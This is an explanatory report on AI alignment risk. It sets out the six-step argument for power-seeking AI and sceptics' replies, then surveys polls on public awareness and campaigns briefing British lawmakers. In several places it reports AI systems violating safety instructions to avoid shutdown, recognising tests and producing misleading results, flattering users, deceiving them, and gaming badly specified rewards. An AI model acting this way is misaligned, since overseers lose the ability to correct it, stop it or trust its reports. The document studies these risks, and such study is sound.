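# Why awareness of AI alignment risk has been limited, and how it is changing

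## What is alignment risk, and what counts as being aware of it?

Alignment risk is the danger that a capable artificial intelligence (AI) system acts on goals nobody intended and causes serious harm. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. The concern is about as old as the computer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, trace it back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. They report that experts still disagree widely, with some finding human extinction plausible and others thinking that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that people would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

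For decades, few people outside a small research community had heard of AI alignment risk. By late 2026, most Americans said they were worried about it when pollsters asked, but far fewer brought it up on their own. Both findings can be right, because "aware" has several meanings. One is being able to give the argument for worrying about the risk, so that argument comes first.

### How a machine comes to have a goal nobody chose

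Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it misbehaves they can look for the faulty line. To build today's AI, developers start with a network of simple processing units, feed it very large amounts of data, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections (the "weights") whenever the output is wrong. Developers choose the data and the score that training is meant to improve. The finished system is a huge collection of numbers with no line that specifies its goal, and researchers still understand its inner workings poorly.

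A "goal" here means an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards in varied circumstances, and it need not involve consciousness or desire. A system can learn the wrong goal in two ways. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes an AI player in a computer race whose developers rewarded it for points, assuming that points meant winning. It learned to circle the course collecting points and never finished. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that sat in the same place in every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores during training, so the researchers could not have known from good scores which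 goal the agent had learned.

Many AI failures are failures of competence rather than alignment, such as when a system that tries to make money on the stock market misjudges a share price. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes misaligned behaviour as unintended but still competent. It compares such behaviour to a heat-seeking missile pursuing the wrong target, rather than a nuclear plant melting down, and to an employee stealing from the company, rather than one giving a bad presentation.

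### The argument in six steps

Carlsmith's report also gave the case for worry its standard form, as a chain of six premises. In everyday words, and with the steps cut a little differently, it runs:

1. Developers will build very capable AI, better than the best people at work that brings power in the world, such as science, strategy or persuasion.
2. Some of this AI will act as an agent, making plans and carrying them out in pursuit of a goal.
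3. Training may give some of these agents goals that nobody intended.
4. Most goals make it useful to stay switched on and to gain resources, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek both.
5. People may fail to notice the problem, or fail to correct it in time.
6. The result could be catastrophic, up to human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of power over its own future.

Carlsmith judged each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, so the probabilities multiply. A reader who gives every premise an 80% chance ends up at about 26% for all of them together. Carlsmith's own total was roughly 5% by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. A person can therefore take alignment risk very seriously while thinking that catastrophe probably won't happen. Someone who firmly rejects even one premise has reason to dismiss the whole argument.

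### Which steps sceptics reject

Some sceptics doubt that anyone will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, let alone superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Of all the objections, this one has held up worst. The Brookings commentary made it in July 2025, arguing partly that progress had slowed. A year later, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists, found that improvement had not slowed and was possibly speeding up.

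Others deny that AI will be an agent in any worrying sense. Brookings, for example, calls AI models "tools, not autonomous beings with their own goals and purposes". Carlsmith had some sympathy with a version of this view in 2021. He expected developers to want agents because agents are useful, but he also noted the poor record of predictions that a machine must do a task the way people do it. Companies have since built agents, and the UN panel describes ones that browse the web, run code and operate entire computers with less and less human oversight. The argument for alignment risk also applies to a tool that competently pursues a badly specified task without inventing purposes of its own, as Brookings concedes a few paragraphs later.

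Much of the serious disagreement is about the step involving unintended goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, which could mean only that a system cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument needs a system so badly misaligned that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goals, and Thorstad finds no example that comes close. Many of the standard examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

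That is decent evidence that the model understands the instruction, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long task when nobody has asked it the moral question. The UN panel reports laboratory cases in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and says that science offers no guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. Neither observation shows misalignment on the scale Thorstad asks for.

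The idea behind the fourth step is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals. A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if somebody switches it off, and the same holds for a robot sent to do almost anything else. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help an agent to achieve most goals.
- Most agents will therefore pursue power.
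- They will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity.

Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish that an AI would use catastrophic means to get things that are useful to it. That claim is much stronger than the claim that some things are useful for many goals. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that an AI would not necessarily use catastrophic means to avoid being switched off just because staying on is useful to it.

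*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a partial defence. Tarsney imagines a rational agent whose final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and counts a sub-goal as convergent, roughly, if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Power meets this test under several definitions of power. But in many situations, nobody can rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without already knowing its goals, so the result predicts little. It predicts more when an agent has a real chance at absolute or near-absolute power, which is the case that people worry about.

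I suspect

 such an agent would have scruples too, a follower of Thorstad might answer. But scruples have to come from training, and whether training reliably instils them is the matter in dispute one step earlier. The quarrel over power therefore leads back to the quarrel over goals, and Tarsney says it is unclear whether that problem will turn out to be hard.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. An agent that sought power would cause this only if people failed to stop it. Carlsmith distinguishes this from an ordinary accident because a capable agent could work against the people containing it, whereas nuclear contamination, however hard to clean up, is not trying to spread. The UN panel adds that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results in them. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before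 December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this step in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but deny that capability has to turn into power, since people can audit and monitor systems, restrict what each one can access, and install circuit breakers that halt it automatically. They also reject superintelligence as a useful concept, because people equipped with AI grow more capable too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with both points in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, particularly with the idea that control is enough without alignment.

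Almost no one disputes the final step, though Thorstad lists philosophers whose views would allow them to. For example, some hold that creating new people does not make the world better, which removes one reason to call a future without humanity a catastrophe.

### Neighbouring worries

People who say that AI is dangerous often mean something other than alignment risk. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends, such as a fraudster who has it write a convincing scam letter. Job loss can result from AI that works exactly as its makers hoped. Bias usually means that a system treats some groups unfairly, for example by marking down job applicants because past employers did. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use and effects on the labour market. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio, who also co-chairs the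 UN panel, made the main distinction when he spoke of catastrophic harm that AI might cause "either on its own or due to malicious users".

Alignment risk overlaps with other AI risks. Like misalignment, bias is unintended by developers, and the UN panel counts sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and confirming what they already believe, as an alignment failure. A person might also deliberately direct an AI system to escape control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. Alignment risk also differs from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Terrorists could threaten everyone by using an obedient AI to build a pathogen, and some misalignment is harmless, as with the AI player that circled the race course. So a respondent who agrees that AI could end humanity may not have heard of alignment risk.

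### Five levels of awareness

A person can be aware of alignment risk in at least five senses:

1. Recognition: having heard of the risk.
2. Unprompted awareness: naming AI as a danger in answer to an open question that does not mention it.
3. Prompted concern: saying one is worried when a survey question names the danger.
4. Understanding: being able to explain the mechanism, at least roughly how an AI system could acquire an unintended goal and why it might then resist correction.
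5. Priority: ranking the risk high among the things one cares about or acts on, which researchers call salience.

People do not acquire these kinds of awareness in a fixed order. Carol, an invented respondent, runs the front desk of a dental practice and once watched a television segment about scientists who fear AI.

| Level | Question | Carol's answer | Aware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Have you heard that AI might escape human control? | Yes, on television | Yes |
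| Unprompted awareness | What most threatens humanity's future? | War, and the climate | No |
| Prompted concern | How worried are you that AI might escape human control? | Somewhat worried | Yes |
| Understanding | How could that happen? | Somebody would hack it | No |
| Priority | Which issues matter most to you? | Rent and health care | No |

If five pollsters each put a different one of these questions to a thousand people exactly like Carol, they could report, without making a mistake, that 100%, 0%, 100%, 0% and 0% of the public is aware of the risk. Carol's answer about hacking also describes misuse, so part of what she is "somewhat worried" about may be misuse rather than alignment risk. A pollster who asked only whether she was worried would not learn this.

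The questions about worry and priority also don't distinguish ignorance from disagreement. Someone who has never heard the argument may say "not worried", but so may someone who knows all six premises and, sharing Thorstad's view, thinks one of them fails. Only the second person is aware of the risk argument. Similarly, the Brookings commentary clearly explains why a superintelligent system told to make paper clips might fight the people trying to stop it, but does not treat the problem as urgent.

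Distinguishing unawareness from disagreement requires separate questions about knowledge and belief. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their familiarity with terms such as "instrumental convergence", on a five-step scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well", and their agreement with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". About a third agreed with that statement. Someone could agree because they have never considered why a system would resist being turned off, or because they have worked through Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control. Familiarity ratings help distinguish these cases, although people who say they know a concept well cannot always explain it.

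The distinction also affects how to judge efforts to inform people. If a campaign taught a thousand people the argument and convinced none of them, a thousand more people would understand alignment risk, but prompted concern would not rise.

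## How many members of the public know of the risk?

About one in three Americans now names AI unprompted when asked what could cause human extinction, up from one in fourteen in late 2022. When pollsters mention the danger first, about three in four say it concerns them. It is much harder to say how many could explain the danger.

### The open question

The unprompted figures come from *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk), the Existential Risk Observatory's latest report on a survey it has run five times since December 2022. The Observatory campaigns for more public awareness, so it has an interest in the results, but its method is simple enough for anyone to judge.

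In the survey, the Observatory asks participants for three events, the most probable first, "that you believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who includes AI among the three counts as aware. The answers "robots" and "computers" also count, but "technology" does not. The participants are adults living in the United States who speak fluent English, recruited through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money.

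| Wave | Named AI | People | Change in points | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | probably 350 | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 350 | +5 | 2.5 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 300 | +3 | 1.0 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 300 | +9 | 2.8 |
| Summer or autumn 2026 | 34% | 300 | +10 | 2.7 |

The Existential Risk Observatory gives 300 as the sample size for the whole series, but one of its earlier reports shows that the April 2023 wave had 350 people, in seven groups of 50. The first wave was probably the same size, because its result to one decimal place was 6.9%, which is possible with 350 people (24 of them) but not with 300.

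Samples this small are noisy. If the true share is 34%, chance differences in who takes part will typically move the result of a 300-person survey by 2.7 points. This is the standard error, the square root of 0.34 × 0.66 / 300. For a share of 24%, it is 2.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two waves is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, which here is 3.7 points.

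The latest rise, of 10 points, is 2.7 standard errors. If awareness had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be due to chance, but the increase over the whole period is about nine standard errors, which chance cannot explain.

The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now rising faster. The figure grew by about 0.45 percentage points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 1.1 points a month since then, if roughly nine months passed before the latest wave. But both rates depend on the December 2025 result of 24%. If that result was a little low by chance, the earlier rate is too low and the later one too high. The difference between the rates is only about 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence of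 an acceleration.

Prolific's members are also not a cross-section of the country, which this arithmetic doesn't account for. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's first study warned that they are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The political skew probably has only a small effect. Biden won about 52% of the two-party vote in 2020, so the panel would have some 22 points too many Democratic voters. In a September 2026 poll described below, Democratic voters were 10 points more likely than Republican voters to see a serious risk from AI. If the gap in unprompted awareness is similar, the skew inflates the Observatory's figure by about two points.

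A bigger problem may be that people who answer online surveys probably encounter AI more often than other people do. If this bias were constant, it would raise every figure in the series without changing the trend. But the platform's membership may have changed since 2022, in which case part of the trend would be an artefact of that change.

The coding rule also misclassifies some people. A respondent who writes "robots" while thinking of a film or of misuse counts as aware. Thorstad, who knows the argument and rejects it, would presumably count as unaware. Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 wave for the Observatory, called this a rough measure and noted that some participants do not take every question seriously. The Observatory puts more weight on the direction of change than on the 34%.

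### Polls that name the danger

Several American pollsters asked about the risk directly in September and October 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents and warnings from the heads of AI companies.

Politico's pollster, Public First, asked the starkest question, surveying 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Some of the 17% may have meant only that a risk almost certainly exists, since it is hard to believe that one adult in six expects AI to destroy humanity.

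The most quoted figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September. It found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm themselves. Most of the rest offered no opinion. Even if everyone who chose autonomous agents is also among the 73% concerned about human survival, more than half of that 73% did not choose them. People who chose misuse may well worry about autonomous AI too, since they could pick only one danger.

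CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, comes closer to alignment risk because it concerns AI that acts without human direction. Most Americans in the poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But "harm" is broad, and a respondent may have been thinking of a self-driving car crash.

In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same about protecting the country's workers. Fortune reported the results in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (8 October 2026).

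This is weak evidence that people know about loss of control in the technical sense, because few people would tell a pollster that human control is unimportant. A year earlier, a majority told the Pew Research Center (2025) that they wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, but a person can want that without having thought about a system that resists being switched off.

*Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports on a four-day Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 20 September. The survey found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Such harm could include mass unemployment or a wave of fraud, so the match with Quinnipiac's 73% is a coincidence and the two figures are separate findings.

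### Why 34% and 73% are compatible

The same public can easily produce both the Observatory's 34% and Quinnipiac's 73%. A woman might put the chance that nuclear war ends humanity this century at 5%, a pandemic at 4%, climate change at 3% and AI at 2%. She would list the first three, and the Observatory would count her as unaware. If Quinnipiac rang her the next day, she could reasonably say that she is very concerned about AI, since a 2% chance of everyone dying is a lot. Her neighbour, who has never thought about the matter, might find the idea plausible when asked and say "somewhat concerned". Both would count towards Quinnipiac's 73% but not the Observatory's 34%.

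One study shows the same difference within a single group. In December 2022, when only 7% of the American participants listed AI, the Existential Risk Observatory also asked everyone in its sample of 500 Americans and Dutch people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. Their average answer, before they saw any material on the subject, was 13.5%. A few very high answers may have raised the average, but many people who had not mentioned AI must have given it a probability above zero.

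Researchers at the think tank Rethink Priorities put an open question to a larger and better sample. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, they asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They weighted the answers to match the population by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. Climate change came up in 58% of the weighted answers, nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in 42%, pandemics in 37%, and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes in 25%. AI came up in 9%, just behind natural disasters.

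A year earlier, the polling company YouGov had given Britons a list of possible causes and let them pick up to three. 17% chose AI or robots, nearly twice the share in the Rethink Priorities survey, even though people picked only about two items each from YouGov's list and nearly everyone filled in all three of Rethink Priorities' blanks. Fewer picks per person should lower the share for every cause, and the share for climate change was much lower with the list, at 38%.

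Rethink Priorities offers two possible explanations. People may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but not say so because it sounds silly, until they see it listed as an acceptable answer. If the second explanation is right, some of the American rise from 7% to 34% could come from people who already had AI in mind and are no longer embarrassed to say so.

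The wording of the closed questions also matters. It takes little worry to be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen, and fewer people agree when the question asks for a stronger belief. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct.

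Several of the stricter measures give similar figures. Quinnipiac found 38% very concerned, Politico's top two answers add up to 37%, and the Observatory's open question gives 34%. But the three surveys questioned different people, so nobody can tell from them how far these groups overlap, or whether the same third of Americans would count as worried on all three measures.

### Britain and the Netherlands

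The British figure of 9% is lower than the American 15% from April 2024, a few months earlier. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance in sampling, but it could come from differences in method. Rethink Priorities weighted its sample, while the Observatory's write-ups describe no weighting. Both used Prolific, and if its American members are more likely than other Americans to think of AI, an American survey using the British methods would have given a figure below 15%.

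In the Observatory's 2022 study, 11% of Dutch participants listed AI, compared with 7% of Americans. If about 150 of the 500 participants were Dutch, as the likely size of the American sample implies, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors and may well be due to chance. Both European figures predate the sharp American rise of 2025 and 2026, so they do not show whether awareness also rose in Europe. They also come from only two north-western European countries, so they may not represent the EU as a whole, let alone China.

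### Has worry risen too?

Prompted concern was already high in 2023. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's summary of a YouGov survey from August 2023, reports that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 is no higher. The two questions differ, since people can believe AI could threaten humanity without being concerned about it. Even so, a figure that started above 70% could not have grown as much as the Observatory's, which nearly tripled between April 2023 and 2026. Most Americans seem to have accepted the idea as soon as they heard it, and more of them now think of it unaided.

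Broader unease about AI has hardly changed since 2023, while unprompted awareness of AI as an extinction risk more than doubled. Each year the Pew Research Center asks Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT launched, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

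Other poll series show some growth in negative views of AI, mostly before the summer of 2026. In April 2025, 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The share was 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and 53% in September, after the summer's warnings. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose slightly, from 36% in August to 39% in September.

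The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed mostly the same people twice. In February and March, 42% expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years. In June and July, 39% did, a change well within the margin of error. The second round ended on 19 July, so it does not reflect the later events of the summer.

Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast, and the share has been fairly steady. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63%. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and the AP-NORC poll found 64% in October. Pew's respondents could say they were not sure, and 16% did, which lowers Pew's figure relative to a poll without that option.

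People's views on the pace of AI development depend heavily on the options a poll offers. When Politico offered two options, 48% of respondents said that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that their systems are safe.

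None of these answers measures awareness of alignment risk, because people who fear for their jobs or object to a nearby data centre also have good reason to want AI to slow down.

### Who is more aware?

Published demographic breakdowns mostly cover general worry about AI, and they only partly agree. Education seems to make little difference. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and asked how risky AI would be for society. Among people with at most a high-school education, 48.3% chose one of the top two answers on a five-step scale, compared with 48.1% of people with a four-year degree. In Britain, Rethink Priorities likewise found no clear link between education and naming AI as an extinction risk. Men may have named it slightly more often than women, but the data were also consistent with no difference.

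Young Americans tend to be more pessimistic than older ones about AI in general. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 rated the risk to society as high, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. Annenberg found that 89% of adults under 30 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 69% of the oldest group. These younger adults were also more likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on the country.

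Polls conflict on whether younger or older adults are more concerned about the speed of AI development. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older, but in YouGov's late May poll, younger adults were more likely to say the pace was about right. Young adults' growing wariness may also have little to do with loss of control, since Park links it to jobs.

Party differences used to be small and may be growing:

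| When | View of AI | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Could someday threaten humanity's existence | 75% | 78% | WIOD |
| October 2025 | High risk for society | 49% | 47% | Eom and colleagues |
| May–June 2026 | Advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | The Express Tribune |
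| October 2026 | Developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | Fortune |

The rows come from different pollsters who asked different questions, so they do not form a proper trend. The two questions on speed are the most alike, and the gap grew from 5 points on the first to about 25 on the second, little more than four months later. Some Republicans may have followed President Trump, who during 2026 publicly opposed slowing AI down and dismissed warnings about existential risk, but two polls are too few to establish this. Even so, most Trump voters in the Politico survey saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

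In Britain in 2024, Reform UK voters tended to be the most likely to name AI as an extinction risk, even though the right-wing party's manifesto did not raise concerns about it. Rethink Priorities advises caution about this result and suggests an explanation that may well be right. Reform voters were much less likely to write down climate change, which left them with space for another answer.

### Can people explain the mechanism?

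Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which he said "the robots came back and killed everybody", and added that people relate to that. Theusch knows what the feared outcome looks like, but a film of this kind does not explain how a system built to do useful work could acquire a goal that nobody gave it.

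Pollsters rarely ask the public whether AI might pursue unintended goals or escape human control. Annenberg asked Americans how they expected AI to affect 13 areas of life, from household utility bills to children's safety online, but loss of control was not among them. The Future of Life Institute found that a majority expect somebody to develop superhuman AI, so the first step of the argument for alignment risk seems fairly familiar.

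The nearest thing to a test comes from Eom and colleagues, who asked respondents whether generative AI systems, the kind that produce text or images, "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% at least somewhat agreed, 33% disagreed and 25% took neither side. The statement is ambiguous, so the 42% did not necessarily reject the idea that an AI system could act on goals of its own. Someone who understands misalignment could also agree, because the AI player that circled the race course did, in one sense, exactly what its developers told it to do. The researchers had also told respondents that some AI can do its work "without human supervision", which may have discouraged a few from agreeing.

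In the same survey, 69.5% thought that using AI in science and technology would have unintended harmful consequences. That is a sensible guess about almost any new technology, and people can make it without knowing how AI systems learn.

The survey's questions about hallucination, the tendency of AI systems to make things up, were much better because they separated recognition from understanding. About 47% of respondents had heard people say that AI can hallucinate, and 40% said they knew what this meant. But 74% knew that an answer might be wrong even when the AI sounded definite, so many people understood the problem without knowing the word for it. The same could be true of "alignment", in which case a survey that tested only the vocabulary would underestimate what people know.

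One of the hallucination questions could be used almost unchanged to ask about alignment risk. Eom and colleagues asked whether AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way, which tests whether people can tell a fault in the system from misuse. About half (49%) correctly disagreed, 15% agreed, and 36% took neither side. Hallucination is a failure that 53% had seen for themselves. Far fewer people have watched an AI system escape human control, so the share who could draw the same distinction there is probably smaller.

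## What do policymakers know, and what limits their knowledge?

Much of the evidence on what lawmakers know about alignment risk comes from people who campaign on it. Their accounts suggest most British parliamentarians knew little about AI of any kind in early 2025. A group of American national security specialists had thought about it far more by 2026, though most of them already worked on AI. In November of that year, the British Prime Minister publicly called for something close to alignment. None of this tests whether an official can explain how an AI system could acquire a goal nobody gave it.

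### Briefings in the British parliaments

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, one of its policy advisers, García Martínez, briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez judged that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had done little more than occasionally ask a chatbot for help with simple tasks, such as writing a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, though one called ChatGPT "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones", and few had followed the wider debate.

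This estimate is a campaigner's impression, not a survey result. The people who accepted a meeting were not a random sample, and the direction of the bias is unclear. They may have known more than their colleagues, since the campaign began by looking for parliamentarians interested in AI, or they may have known less, if people who already understood the subject saw no need for a 45-minute introduction.

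ControlAI also has an interest in reporting low awareness, because it seeks funding to raise awareness through briefings. Writing for the group in March 2026, Andrea (2026) still claimed that awareness of the extinction risk from superintelligence "barely exists" among decision makers and the public. By then, about a quarter of the Existential Risk Observatory's American participants named AI as an extinction risk unprompted, so the claim was exaggerated, at least for the public.

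The 80 to 85% figure also describes familiarity with AI in general. The only evidence on alignment itself is anecdotal, but it is more revealing. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a follow-up covering 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, García Martínez (2026) recalls that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists a shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to do so. Those who were surprised had not yet met the idea that training can produce goals nobody chose. Some parliamentarians also assumed that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme.

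García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who had similar experiences in Washington. In February 2025, a member of Congress did not know that people cannot simply inspect a language model and see how it works. Two months later, the director of a district office asked for materials to help explain what a data centre is.

### From one in three to one in two

ControlAI asked the parliamentarians it met to sign a public statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, about 9% of all UK parliamentarians. Of these, 93 were at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two houses, so roughly 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

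The share of briefed parliamentarians who signed seems to have grown. In May 2025, García Martínez put it at one in three. A year later, lgonza (2026), who co-wrote an assessment of the campaign, put it at about 48.5%. The later rate counts only politicians who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began, so it excludes those who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting.

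Those exclusions make the rate a fairer measure of a briefing's effect, but they also show how many people signed without being briefed first. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings. If each had been a first meeting with a single politician who was not yet a supporter, a 48.5% rate would have produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so of the 125 would have come from elsewhere. This is only a rough estimate, since some meetings were of other kinds, including one with the Prime Minister's office.

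Neither rate covers the parliamentarians who never accepted an invitation, and they are the great majority. It would be a mistake to infer that half of them would sign if briefed.

Several things could explain the rise from a third to a half. The two rates may be defined differently, people briefed in early 2025 have had longer to decide, and ControlAI kept revising its pitch. The signatures probably helped too. García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, and that numbers then grew steadily to 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to engage once people they trusted had done so. ControlAI says its aim is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. An MP who signs because colleagues have signed adds to this common knowledge, but may have learned less about AI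 than the first ten did.

lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and placed it among the fastest they found. ControlAI gained 125 signatories in 16 months, a rate of about 94 a year. Zero Hour, which seeks support for a climate and nature bill, gained 246 in five and a half years, or about 45 a year.

The people who made this comparison are close to ControlAI. They disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that they let ControlAI comment on their draft before publication. They also chose the comparators and judged how novel and how demanding each campaign's request was. The result depends heavily on these judgements because the campaigns differ so widely. One of the eight, for example, collected pledges from voters rather than politicians. Fast recruitment is evidence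 of good campaigning, but a campaign can recruit quickly without teaching anyone how misalignment arises.

### What a signature shows

The statement's signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which those experts did in a short statement in 2023. The signatories praise specialised AI but say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the UK to pass the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful AI.

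None of this mentions unintended goals or people losing the ability to correct a system, so an MP could sign in good conscience without understanding alignment risk. One MP might sign out of fear that a hostile state will build superintelligence and use it against Britain. Another, who does understand alignment risk, might sign because nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its developers intend.

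García Martínez calls a public stance a verifiable signal that lawmakers understand the issue, care about it and want others to know. It is decent evidence for the last two. Staffers and MPs had warned ControlAI that no politician would sign anything containing the word "extinction", so the signatories were apparently willing to accept some risk of looking foolish. It is weaker evidence that they understand the issue, partly because each signatory had just heard the argument from a skilled advocate, and nobody appears to have checked what they remembered six months later.

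A missing signature is also poor evidence of ignorance, since a parliamentarian may accept the whole argument and still dislike the proposed regulation.

Some supporters' later actions are more informative. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would allow a minister to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. According to Andrea, the amendment describes superintelligent AI as able to "escape human oversight", which is much closer to loss of control than anything in the campaign statement. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, so the wording is partly ControlAI's, but the co-sponsors were prepared to defend it. The campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords.

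### American national security specialists

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed people who knew the subject much better. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), it collected answers from 111 practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They included former under secretaries, retired generals, intelligence officials and congressional staff, along with some academics and technical experts. Most (87%) had served in the US government or still did.

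| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI match humans in all domains? | Median 2032; 80% expected it by 2035 |
| When will it far surpass them? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
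| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority said below 1% |

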